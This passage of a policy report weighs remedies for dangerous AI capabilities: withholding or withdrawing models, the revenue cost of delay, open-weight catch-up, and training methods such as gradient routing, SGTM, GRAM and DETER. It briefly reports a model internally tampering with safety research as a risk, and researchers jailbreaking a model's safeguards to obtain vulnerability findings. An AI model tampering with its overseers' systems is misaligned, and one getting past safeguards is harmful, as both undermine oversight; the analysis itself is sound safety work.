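| Withdrawal | All customers, from that day | Usually continues | Still possible | Anyone can use answers they saved earlier |
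| Abandonment | Everyone | Ends | Possible until the developer deletes every copy | Only text the model has already written |

Delaying a model's release does not address the risks of using it internally, which are easy to overlook. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview across the company on February 24, weeks before it announced the model in April. It first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, its first review of this kind. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic considers how a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research.

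A withheld model can also pass on some of its hazard if the developer uses it to generate training data for a model it releases. Anthropic says Mythos Preview was trained partly on data generated by other models.

Abandoning a model removes the most danger, but only if the developer also deletes the checkpoints and backups. The developer may be reluctant to delete them, since it needs a working copy to study the hazard or test a filter. No developer abandoned its model in the three 2026 cases. A developer that abandoned a model would still have its data, research results and a working recipe, so its next model would probably have the same capability unless the developer changed the training.

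### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it found in tests that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. The same skill can help defenders repair flaws and attackers exploit them, so Anthropic gave the model to a small group of partners for defensive work only.

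Anthropic's safety policy did not require this. Under that policy, the company assessed the risks from known chemical and biological weapons, new weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not from hacking, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. A developer's published thresholds are therefore an incomplete guide to when it will hold a model back.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partner programme's first members. Anthropic added more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the programme later added about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. With roughly 200 members, the programme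 depends on the security of many staff accounts. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview had already shown that a restricted model can reach people its developer didn't choose.

Anthropic also used the time to build safeguards. In the month before its next launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong protections, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Partners received the less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.

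### The June withdrawal

Three days after that launch, on June 12, a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban included the company's own foreign employees, so in this case the restriction also covered some internal use. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale.

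The order followed a finding by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic checked, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

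If that is right, the withdrawal removed very little danger. But Anthropic had a strong interest in judging the flaw minor, and the directive did not explain the government's concern. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) quotes the technology investor David Sacks, who said the company had "refused to fix" a jailbreak. It also cites a press report of suspicions that Chinese labs were distilling the model. Cutting off customers would have stopped anyone from collecting more of the model's answers to train on, but they would still have had the answers they had already collected.

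Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, nearly 19 days after it became unavailable. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.

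Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process for doing so.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case falls between the other two. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, at the US government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies took part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them, but OpenAI said only that it had told the government they were taking part.

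In OpenAI's own tests, Sol, the most capable of the three versions, did not reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the model found bugs and some building blocks of exploits in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not assemble a complete working attack unaided. OpenAI still cited the large increase in ability and the limits of benchmark thresholds as its own reasons for a phased release. It also said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

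OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that an executive order earlier that month had also called for a voluntary scheme, in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. But the government had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks before, which must have made the request hard to refuse. A notice on OpenAI's community forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, gave July 9 as the date of the wider release, so the delay lasted 13 days.

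### What a month's delay costs

Neither company seems to publish its revenue by model, but a rough estimate is possible:

Cost of a month's delay ≈ one month's revenue × share that depends on the new model

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that the company's annualised revenue, the current pace extended over a full year, was $80 billion by the end of October. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts the company's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November.

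| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average month, July to September | $5.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Rise since the previous quarter's average month | $1.8 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Latest monthly rate | $6.7 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 10 to 30 percent of the latest rate | $0.7 to $2.0 billion | $0.4 to $1.3 billion |

A whole month's revenue is far too high an estimate of what a short delay would cost, because most customers can keep using older models. The increase in revenue since the previous quarter is a more sensible upper limit. At both companies that increase is about a third of revenue, and it reflects everything that changed, including several new models, new customers and heavier use of old products. Some of a new model's sales also replace sales of the old one, often at a lower price. Price cuts on new versions and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between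 the two quarters.

The June withdrawal is the closest thing to an experiment at the low end. Both before and after the ban, FutureSearch forecast that Anthropic's annualised revenue would be $93 billion in May 2027. One reason the forecast didn't change was that Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, ran on models the order didn't cover. The evidence is weak, because customers had had Fable 5 for only three days and FutureSearch expected it to return long before May. Still, a company with several good models on sale evidently doesn't lose most of its income when one is withdrawn for a few weeks.

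It therefore seems fair to credit a leading model with 10 to 30 percent of its developer's revenue, although the lower figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. At OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rate, the 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 would have cost $140 million to $430 million in sales. The lost profit would be smaller, because OpenAI would not have needed chips to run the model for customers during the delay. Anthropic was short of chips that quarter, so it rented extra computing power at high prices, which helped push it into an operating loss.

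A long delay could cost more than this suggests, because customers may leave for a better model and not return. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Even without such losses, withholding a leading model for the half-year that retraining might take would cost Anthropic $4 billion to $12 billion in sales. The computing for the main retraining example costs $1.1 billion, so the delay would cost a company this size more than the computing, unless it had another strong model to sell in the meantime.

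### Whether others catch up anyway

A developer may doubt that this money buys much safety if somebody else will soon publish an equally dangerous model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cyber capability. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months before. On that estimate, a developer that restricts a model for a year keeps its hacking ability from attackers for only about half that time.

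In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at a slightly shorter 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, one of those closed models.

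AISI then tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The model got only as far as one released nearly seven months earlier. Long attacks are closer to what real intruders do, so the longer lag is probably more relevant, though AISI had fewer tests of this kind and treats them as weaker evidence. AISI also cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

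Closed competitors catch up sooner. OpenAI reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. That matters less for safety, because OpenAI can put safeguards around its model and withdraw it if the safeguards fail.

The lag can also change. If rivals train on a leading model's answers, restricting the model may slow them down, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Developers of open-weight models can delay release too. In August, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Abdullahi writes in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company delayed publishing the weights while it finished its safety work.

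Even a temporary lead is valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems. That was the purpose of Glasswing, and Anthropic said at the start that Mythos Preview had already identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities. If open-weight models reach Mythos Preview's level 6 to 7 months after April, the partners had until October or November to fix what it found. The same delay would be much less useful if the model sat unused.

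After finding a flaw, partners need enough time to distribute a fix as well as write it, because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. In another October study, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 examine Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. People who haven't installed an update are therefore briefly in more danger than before the fix was published.

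There is no sign yet of a broad rise in harm. Polls from June and September 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found no detectable increase in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents since Fable 5's launch. The polls can't show whether restricting Mythos Preview helped, and they would miss most attacks on companies and governments. Axios mentions one such attack, in which researchers found that hackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

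A lead is harder to use against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine has to be tested and manufactured, and six months is a short time for that. The catch-up argument is also less certain for biology, since AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. A developer that holds back a biologically dangerous model would mostly gain time to strengthen its classifiers or train a filtered replacement.

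## Training methods that make later removal cheap

Unlearning is hard because ordinary training spreads what a model learns about a subject across weights that it also uses for everything else. A developer worried about a hazardous subject can confine the model's knowledge of it to a small, known set of weights during pretraining, then delete those weights if evaluations show that the model is dangerous. The developer can also train the model against the subject from the beginning. Both approaches avoid a second training run, but the developer has to choose one, and usually specify the subject, before the first run starts.

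### Controlling where a model learns

At each training step, the model predicts some text, and the training program measures the error and works backwards through the model to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect it. These values, called gradients, determine how far each weight moves. In gradient routing, the program also applies a mask that depends on the text. Weights with a mask value of 1 learn from the text as usual, while those with a value of 0 are not changed by it. For virology text, for example, the mask can block learning in all but a few marked weights. The model still uses all its weights to predict the text, but only the marked ones learn from it.

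Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, trained a model with 303 million weights and routed a single token, "California", to one position in the model's internal activity. After training, that position was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. They call this absorption. Their explanation is that once the marked weights predict one kind of text well, they also reduce the errors on similar text, so the other weights have less to learn from it. Absorption is useful because a developer will never find every hazardous document. If a filter misses one, the whole model learns from it, but with absorption much of the learning still happens in the marked weights.

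Their test on virology was promising but messy. In a model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to a small region, then deleted the region. At first this raised the loss more on ordinary web pages (by 1.94) than on WMDP papers about hazardous biology (by 1.69). A little more training on web pages repaired most of the general damage. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on two of the WMDP papers, its loss was still 0.18 above the original level on hazardous biology, compared with 0.03 on web pages.

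### SGTM: reserving part of each layer

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a less disruptive version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. In their largest experiment, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which process each word separately. They then trained on three groups of articles in different ways:

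| Articles | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Treated as unlabelled | All | All |

Training on the second group teaches the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them later does less harm. Shilov and colleagues put a random tenth of the non-biology articles in this group and the rest in the third group. The third group therefore also contained most of the biology that the labels had missed. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

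The researchers compared the SGTM model with two models trained on filtered data, one without the biology articles and the other also without medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The SGTM model was worse at predicting biology than either filtered model, but it kept more of the neighbouring sciences than the strictly filtered one. They then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. This took 92 million tokens of biology each for the SGTM model and the strictly filtered model, 85 million for the other filtered model, and only 13 million for a model treated with RMU.

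The original training data contained about 137 million tokens labelled as biology, so catching up took about two-thirds as much text as the biology filter had removed. SGTM's small lead over that filter may only reflect a slightly weaker model. When Shilov and colleagues used a less-trained filtered model that matched the SGTM model's general ability, the two models recovered at about the same pace in the later stages. SGTM therefore seems about as durable as filtering in this test. SGTM also slowed general learning by 5 to 6 percent, which would add $55 million to $66 million to the cost of the $1.1 billion run priced earlier.

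SGTM's main advantage is that it still works when some labels are missing. In a separate experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers tried to remove Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount. The share of Spanish that leaked into the rest of the model also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But Spanish shares few words with English, so it is probably much easier to isolate than virology is from the rest of biology.

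### GRAM: a module for each subject

In the July 2026 study that used maximum entropy as a comparison, Roland and colleagues were mainly testing a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It gives each hazardous subject its own removable module, so a developer can take out virology and leave nuclear physics in. The modules sit beside the main processing block in every layer:

Layer output = main block(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + … + m₄ × module₄(x)

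Here x is the layer's input, and each m is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off. In a model with 800 million weights, each module was a tenth as wide as the main block and had 49 million weights across all the layers.

On virology text, the training program always turns on and updates the virology module, but it updates the shared weights only half the time, at random. On general text, it always updates the shared weights, and a fifth of the time it also turns on and updates a randomly chosen module, so that the model works well whether modules are on or off. After training, the developer removes a subject by deleting its module.

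Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler account, in which the shared weights never learn from hazardous text. That would isolate the hazardous subject better but waste some useful training. On children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often the shared weights learned from the restricted topics. They measured the results with a compute ratio, where 1 means that a model predicts text as well as one trained on everything. Going from never to always raised the ratio for general text from 0.90 to 0.97. But it also made removal almost ineffective, raising the ratio for the removed topics, after fine-tuning, from 0.78 to 0.97.

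The most important comparison was with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method. It trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while the original weights stay fixed. Roland and colleagues trained a base model on general text only, then trained one adapter for each restricted subject. Without the adapters, the result is a filtered model. LoRA therefore lets a developer add hazardous knowledge back for approved users, while GRAM includes that knowledge from the start and lets the developer remove it.

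For the 800-million-weight models, the restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each alongside 16 billion general ones. GRAM and LoRA both came close to separately filtered models, on the subjects they kept and on those they removed. They also resisted fine-tuning on half a million tokens about as well, though that is a very small attack. The earlier experiment on children's stories, with models of about 26 million weights, gives exact compute ratios:

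| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Maximum entropy unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models score 0.78 on removed topics, because a model trained on 44 other kinds of story can predict most of the words in a story about aliens. LoRA's lower scores on removed topics are probably partly due to its weaker performance overall.

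Roland and colleagues report that GRAM needs a fifth as much training compute as filtering to produce all five versions they tested, one with no restricted subjects and four with one each. A developer that plans to release only one model needs one training run with either method, but GRAM's run produces both a full model and a restricted one, so the developer can wait for the evaluations before choosing which to release.

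GRAM's four modules can be on or off in 16 combinations. When Roland and colleagues turned on all four, GRAM predicted virology as well as it did with only the virology module on, although it had never trained with all four on. LoRA got worse at every subject when they combined its adapters, so it is less suitable for a customer who needs several restricted subjects at once.

### Half the labels missing

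GRAM and LoRA differed more when Roland and colleagues deleted half the labels from the training data of models with 400 million weights. For filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabelled text as general text, so the base model learned from any virology in it. For GRAM, they turned on every module when training on the unlabelled text and updated all the weights. After removal, GRAM's average compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA.

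Absorption is the likely explanation. The online essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* describes the marked weights as a "path of least resistance" for hazardous facts, because storing the same fact twice is unnecessary. A commenter replies that leading developers will probably care more about lost performance. In the half-labelled test, that loss was small, with a ratio on general text of 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering.

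The missing labels were random, though, so each module was still trained on labelled examples of every common kind of document in its subject. That makes the test easier than real life, where a classifier tends to miss the same kinds repeatedly, such as informal posts or text in other languages. A module may not absorb documents unlike any it was trained on. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

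### How far the GRAM results go

The researchers trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and its results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The 5-billion-weight model did unexpectedly well on the virology it was meant to keep, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they ran the training. Larger models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the removed subjects, and fine-tuning recovered less of the removed knowledge.

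These results are relative, and the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. CB-1 is an absolute threshold based on what a person can do with the model's help, regardless of what an unfiltered version could have done. A leading model without its virology module might therefore still not fall below CB-1, even if the compute ratio improves.

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. All the results measure next-token prediction, which is a weak indicator of a model's skill at laboratory troubleshooting or hacking. The cybersecurity module, for example, learned from research papers, so removing it might leave most of a model's ability to find flaws in code. It is also unclear whether teaching the model to follow instructions during post-training would spread a module's knowledge into the shared weights or reinforce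 the separation.

Researchers have begun to apply the idea to later stages of training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses two adapters during reinforcement learning, one to keep and one to discard. When the trainer detects unwanted behaviour, it blocks the update to the first adapter and doubles the update to the second. A developer could try routing offensive hacking exercises to the second adapter instead of leaving them out of post-training.

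### DETER: training against the subject

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, is meant to make the whole model bad at the subject and slow to learn it. They first apply the medical filter described earlier, then use the most medical quarter of the removed text as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on these examples, which makes the model worse at predicting them. If all the steps are the same size, this adds about 2 percent to the compute.

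The table shows how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model with about 1 billion weights needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on them:

| Method | Tokens of medical papers needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 2.09 million |

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the model they had already trained on filtered data, so the RMU figure shows only how little RMU added to filtering. This experiment doesn't test unlearning on an unfiltered model, which is what a developer with a dangerous finished model would be attempting.

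DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from threefold at 113 million weights to twentyfold at 1 billion. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is a tiny amount of fine-tuning, which would cost about 34 cents in chip time at the rate Maiwald and colleagues estimated for a larger language model. Another limitation is that the measure, loss on medical papers, partly reflects how familiar a model is with their style.

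Glarou and Jaggi also measured how well the models predicted correct answers to medical questions, which is more informative. On that measure, DETER outperformed document filtering through an attack of about 16 million tokens, but by the end it was no better than token filtering. They have not yet tried combining DETER with token filtering. All the models were small, and the experiments used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject.

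A training program uses running averages of recent gradients to adjust the weights, and it mattered a great deal whether the ordinary steps and the steps against medicine shared those averages. When they did, the model looked much worse at medicine after pretraining, but nearly all of the extra effect vanished in the first few steps of the attack. Sharing them also badly damaged the model's knowledge of biology. Separate averages avoided most of that damage and gave similar or better resistance to the attack.

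Glarou and Jaggi also tried starting the suppression 60 percent of the way through pretraining. In a model with 521 million weights, this gave somewhat more resistance than starting at the beginning, though it also reduced biology performance more. A late start might help a developer whose checkpoints begin to look dangerous halfway through a run. But in that experiment the training data excluded medical documents from the start, and in their smallest model, suppression without filtering gave a clearly worse balance between resistance and general ability.

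### What the developer can still decide

| Method | What the developer chooses before training | What it can do after the evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| SGTM | One subject | Keep or delete the reserved weights |
| GRAM | A list of subjects | Keep or delete any combination of modules |
| LoRA on a filtered base | A list of subjects to filter out | Add knowledge of a subject back by training an adapter |
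| DETER | One subject to filter out and suppress | Release the model or withhold it; restoring the subject takes more training |

SGTM and GRAM leave the developer the most options. If the evaluations find no danger, the developer can release the full model with only a small loss of performance. If they find danger, the developer can repeat the evaluations with the module switched off. This would also help to show where the hazard comes from, because if the model still crosses the threshold without its virology module, the hazard must have another source.

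However, the developer ends up with a dangerous full model to guard, and anyone who stole it would get the modules too. With LoRA, the developer can evaluate the filtered base first and never train the adapter if no approved customer needs it. DETER also avoids creating a dangerous version, but biologists who need the missing knowledge would have to use a different model.

None of these methods helps much with a hazard that nobody foresaw. If the developer labelled virology documents but the evaluations find a danger in chemistry, the chemistry knowledge is spread through the shared weights, as in any other model. A general skill such as finding software flaws presents the same problem, because there may be no suitable set of documents to label.

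*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a method that aims to avoid the need to identify the hazard before training. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion weights on Wikipedia and gave each of about 6 million articles its own random selection of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000 in each layer. Facts found in only one article tend to be stored in that article's neurons, where fewer other articles interfere. Switching off those neurons after training removed such facts about as well as retraining without the article, and required no further training.

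This method works better for a copyright complaint about one article than for removing a dangerous subject. Facts that appear in several articles stay in the shared neurons by design, and the same dangerous fact often appears in several papers. Permanently deleting neurons, which an open-weight release would require, is harder still. Each article uses 1.25 percent of the pool, so deleting the neurons for 400 articles would leave only about 0.7 percent of the pool intact and destroy much of what the model learned from millions of others. The developer could treat a whole subject as one source, as Ghosal and colleagues did successfully with the Harry Potter books, but would again have to choose the subject beforehand.

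Some models allow a similar separation after training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX compares how often the router picks each expert for hazardous and general text, then copies the experts that lean most towards hazardous text and weakens the originals. It trains the copies on hazardous text and the originals on general text, while teaching the router to keep the two apart. The developer then deletes the copies and uses a light round of RMU to clean up what remains.

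On a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, REX lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 83.2 to 32.4 percent, and putting the deleted experts back raised it to 80.8. The MMLU score fell from 82.4 to 77.2 percent. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the REX model scored 42.8 percent on WMDP-Bio, while the score of a model treated with RMU alone had risen from 44.1 to 78.3. But Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the REX model with the removable experts in place and deleted them afterwards, so those experts could take up much of what the model relearned. The result is good evidence that a developer can do its own post-training without undoing the removal. Someone who downloaded the weights would fine-tune a model without those experts, and the developer would need to test that case before publishing the weights.

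## Comparing the remedies, and when filtering beforehand pays

No remedy is best in every respect. Roland and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the training methods they compared, and say the right choice depends on the use. A developer that has not yet started training also has to decide whether to pay for a filter now or risk needing a remedy later.

### The remedies side by side

The figures below are for the main retraining example, a $1.1 billion training run at a company about the size of Anthropic. The last three columns rate how well each remedy works against service users, fine-tuning customers and weight holders. These ratings are judgements, and the experiments behind them mostly used small models.

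| Remedy | Compute | Delay | Upkeep | Benign ability lost | Service users | Fine-tuning customers | Weight holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on filtered data | $1.1 billion | About half a year | Low | Some nearby biology | Strong, unless the model can read the missing papers | Strong against harmless data, moderate against hazardous papers | Moderate |
| Unlearning | About $8 million | Days to weeks | New tests after every change to the model | Often a good deal of nearby biology | Moderate | Weak | Weak, though newer methods do better in small tests |
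| Distilling an unlearned model | $0.9 to $1.2 billion | Several months | Low | Whatever unlearning damaged, and a little more | Moderate | Unproven for large models | Unproven for large models |
| Deployment safeguards | About 1 to 5 percent of running costs | None if ready, otherwise three months or more | High | Little, apart from mistaken refusals | Strong against novices, weaker against experts | Moderate, if the developer checks the training examples | None |
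| Withholding | None | Weeks, or permanent | Guarding the weights | All of it, for people without access | Complete for those it excludes | Complete for those it excludes | None if someone steals the weights |

A developer should start with the last three columns, because a remedy that fails against the people who will have the model isn't worth using. Among the remedies that work against those people, delay usually matters more than compute. Half a year without a leading model would cost a company of this size $4 billion to $12 billion in sales, several times the cost of retraining.

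The "moderate" rating for retraining may be too high. O'Brien (2026), who led the paper on filtering, worries in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that it "painted a too rosy picture". Filtering stopped the models from learning the material, but O'Brien now calls it insufficient on its own for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them or put the removed papers in the prompt.

### Choosing for the two invented cases

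In the biology case, a company wants to publish the weights of a model that scores far above experts on virology tests. Safeguards would not work once the weights were published, and on present evidence neither would unlearning. The company's remaining options are to keep the weights private and offer the model as a service with safeguards, retrain it on filtered data, or shelve it.

The guarded service is the best choice for this model if the company can run one. It needs no new training run, and the company can withdraw it if later tests confirm the danger. The company should then filter the data for its next model and publish that model if it passes relearning tests and practical tasks. Spending $1.1 billion to retrain the current model makes sense only if open publication is central to the business and no new run is due soon. A company that can't run a service should hold the weights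 until a filtered model is ready.

Even a filtered model that passed those tests might not withstand a group with good papers and time to experiment. Before publishing, the company should compare its model with the open models already available. If those give a novice as much help with virology, publishing another adds little danger. If the new model is much better at planning and troubleshooting, filtering may not be enough protection, because an attacker can supply the missing facts.

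In the cyber case, a company sells access only through its own service, and its model can break into well-protected test systems unaided. Filtering and unlearning are poor choices because the skill comes largely from general programming ability. According to O'Brien, the Chinese company Moonshot recently said it had filtered training data for a new Kimi model. Reuters reported that Moonshot had curbed the model's hacking ability, but O'Brien thinks the results on the company's private benchmarks look weak.

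This company should restrict the model to vetted defenders, log everything they do, and open it to the public once its classifiers have withstood serious attacks. It should also set a target date for the public release, because open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by six to seven months. A year-long restriction therefore costs twice as much as a six-month one but protects people for little longer. Anthropic released a guarded model of the same class about two months after announcing Mythos Preview. A two-month restriction would cost a company of Anthropic's size $1.4 billion to $4 billion in sales, less whatever the defenders pay. The company has to guard the weights both during the restriction and afterwards.

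### A break-even rule

A developer that has not started training can either train on unfiltered data and pay for a remedy if the model crosses a hazard threshold, or filter the data first and pay for a remedy only if the filter fails.

Let F be the full cost of filtering, including any usefulness the model loses. Let p be the chance that an unfiltered model crosses the threshold, q the share of those crossings that filtering would prevent, and R the cost of the cheapest acceptable remedy afterwards. The expected costs are:

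Without filtering = p × R

With filtering = F + p × (1 − q) × R

Filtering is cheaper when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

F < p × q × R

Dividing both sides by q × R gives the value of p at which the two policies cost the same:

Break-even p = F ÷ (q × R)

Suppose F is $110 million, with $10 million for computation and $100 million for lost usefulness. Filtering for a $1.1 billion training run would cost about $9 million at the ratio of filtering to training compute that O'Brien and colleagues reported. That estimate is probably too high for a large model, but the developer also has to pay for small trial runs. The $100 million is an assumption. A model that earns $700 million a month would lose that much if filtering reduced its sales by 1.2 percent over a year.

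With q at 0.8 and retraining as the only acceptable remedy, the calculation is:

$110 million ÷ (0.8 × $1,100 million) = 12.5 percent

A developer should therefore filter if it sees more than a one-in-eight chance of crossing the threshold. If filtering doesn't make the model less useful, F is only $10 million and the break-even p falls to 1.1 percent.

But if the developer would accept safeguards that cost $50 million, $110 million of filtering never pays on cost alone. Even if the model were certain to cross the threshold, filtering would save only $40 million on average, so break-even p is an impossible 275 percent.

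The $50 million estimate for classifiers depends heavily on how much people use the model. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says classifiers for biological weapons cost close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some models. At that rate, classifiers would cost $50 million for a model that costs $1 billion to run over its lifetime. For a very popular model that costs $20 billion to run, they would cost $1 billion, and break-even p would be 13.8 percent, almost the same as for retraining. The newest classifiers probably add only about 0.8 percent, so they would cost $160 million for the same model, and break-even p would be 86 percent. Cheaper classifiers therefore weaken the financial case for filtering as well as the case for retraining.

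### Adding the cost of delay

These figures for R leave out the sales the developer loses while applying the remedy. The next table adds them, keeping q at 0.8 and using the earlier estimate that a leading model brings in $0.7 billion to $2 billion a month at a company of Anthropic's size.

| Remedy afterwards | R | Break-even p if F is $110 million | Break-even p if F is $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
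| Retraining, ignoring delay | $1.1 billion | 12.5% | 1.1% |
| Retraining, with $4 billion in lost sales | $5.1 billion | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Retraining, with $12 billion in lost sales | $13.1 billion | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Safeguards, ready at launch | $50 million | Never pays | 25% |
| Safeguards, ready three months late, with $2.1 billion in lost sales | $2.15 billion | 6.4% | 0.6% |

A company with working classifiers has no financial reason to buy the $110 million filter, but one that would need three months to build them should filter if it sees more than about a 6 percent chance of a crossing. The second company could also start building classifiers early, which may be the better investment because it can use them on later models and for other hazards.

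The lost profit would be smaller than the lost sales. If half of the $4 billion would have been profit, the break-even p for retraining rises from 2.7 to 4.4 percent. The developer may also have another strong model to sell, or may sell the dangerous one behind safeguards while it trains the replacement. But a company that finds the model acceptable with safeguards has little reason to retrain, unless it wants to publish the weights.

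Filtering can cause delays too. Delaying a launch by one week would cost at least $160 million at these rates, more than F, and would raise that 2.7 percent to 6.6 percent. A developer should therefore build and test the filter while still preparing for the main run.

### Estimating p and q

For a leading developer and a known hazard, p is fairly easy to estimate. Anthropic already treats its top models as able to help people make known biological weapons, so without filtering its next one will almost certainly reach that threshold. For a small model, p is close to zero. It is hardest to estimate for a developer somewhat behind the leaders, but that developer can at least test its previous model and look at what happened with other models of similar ability.

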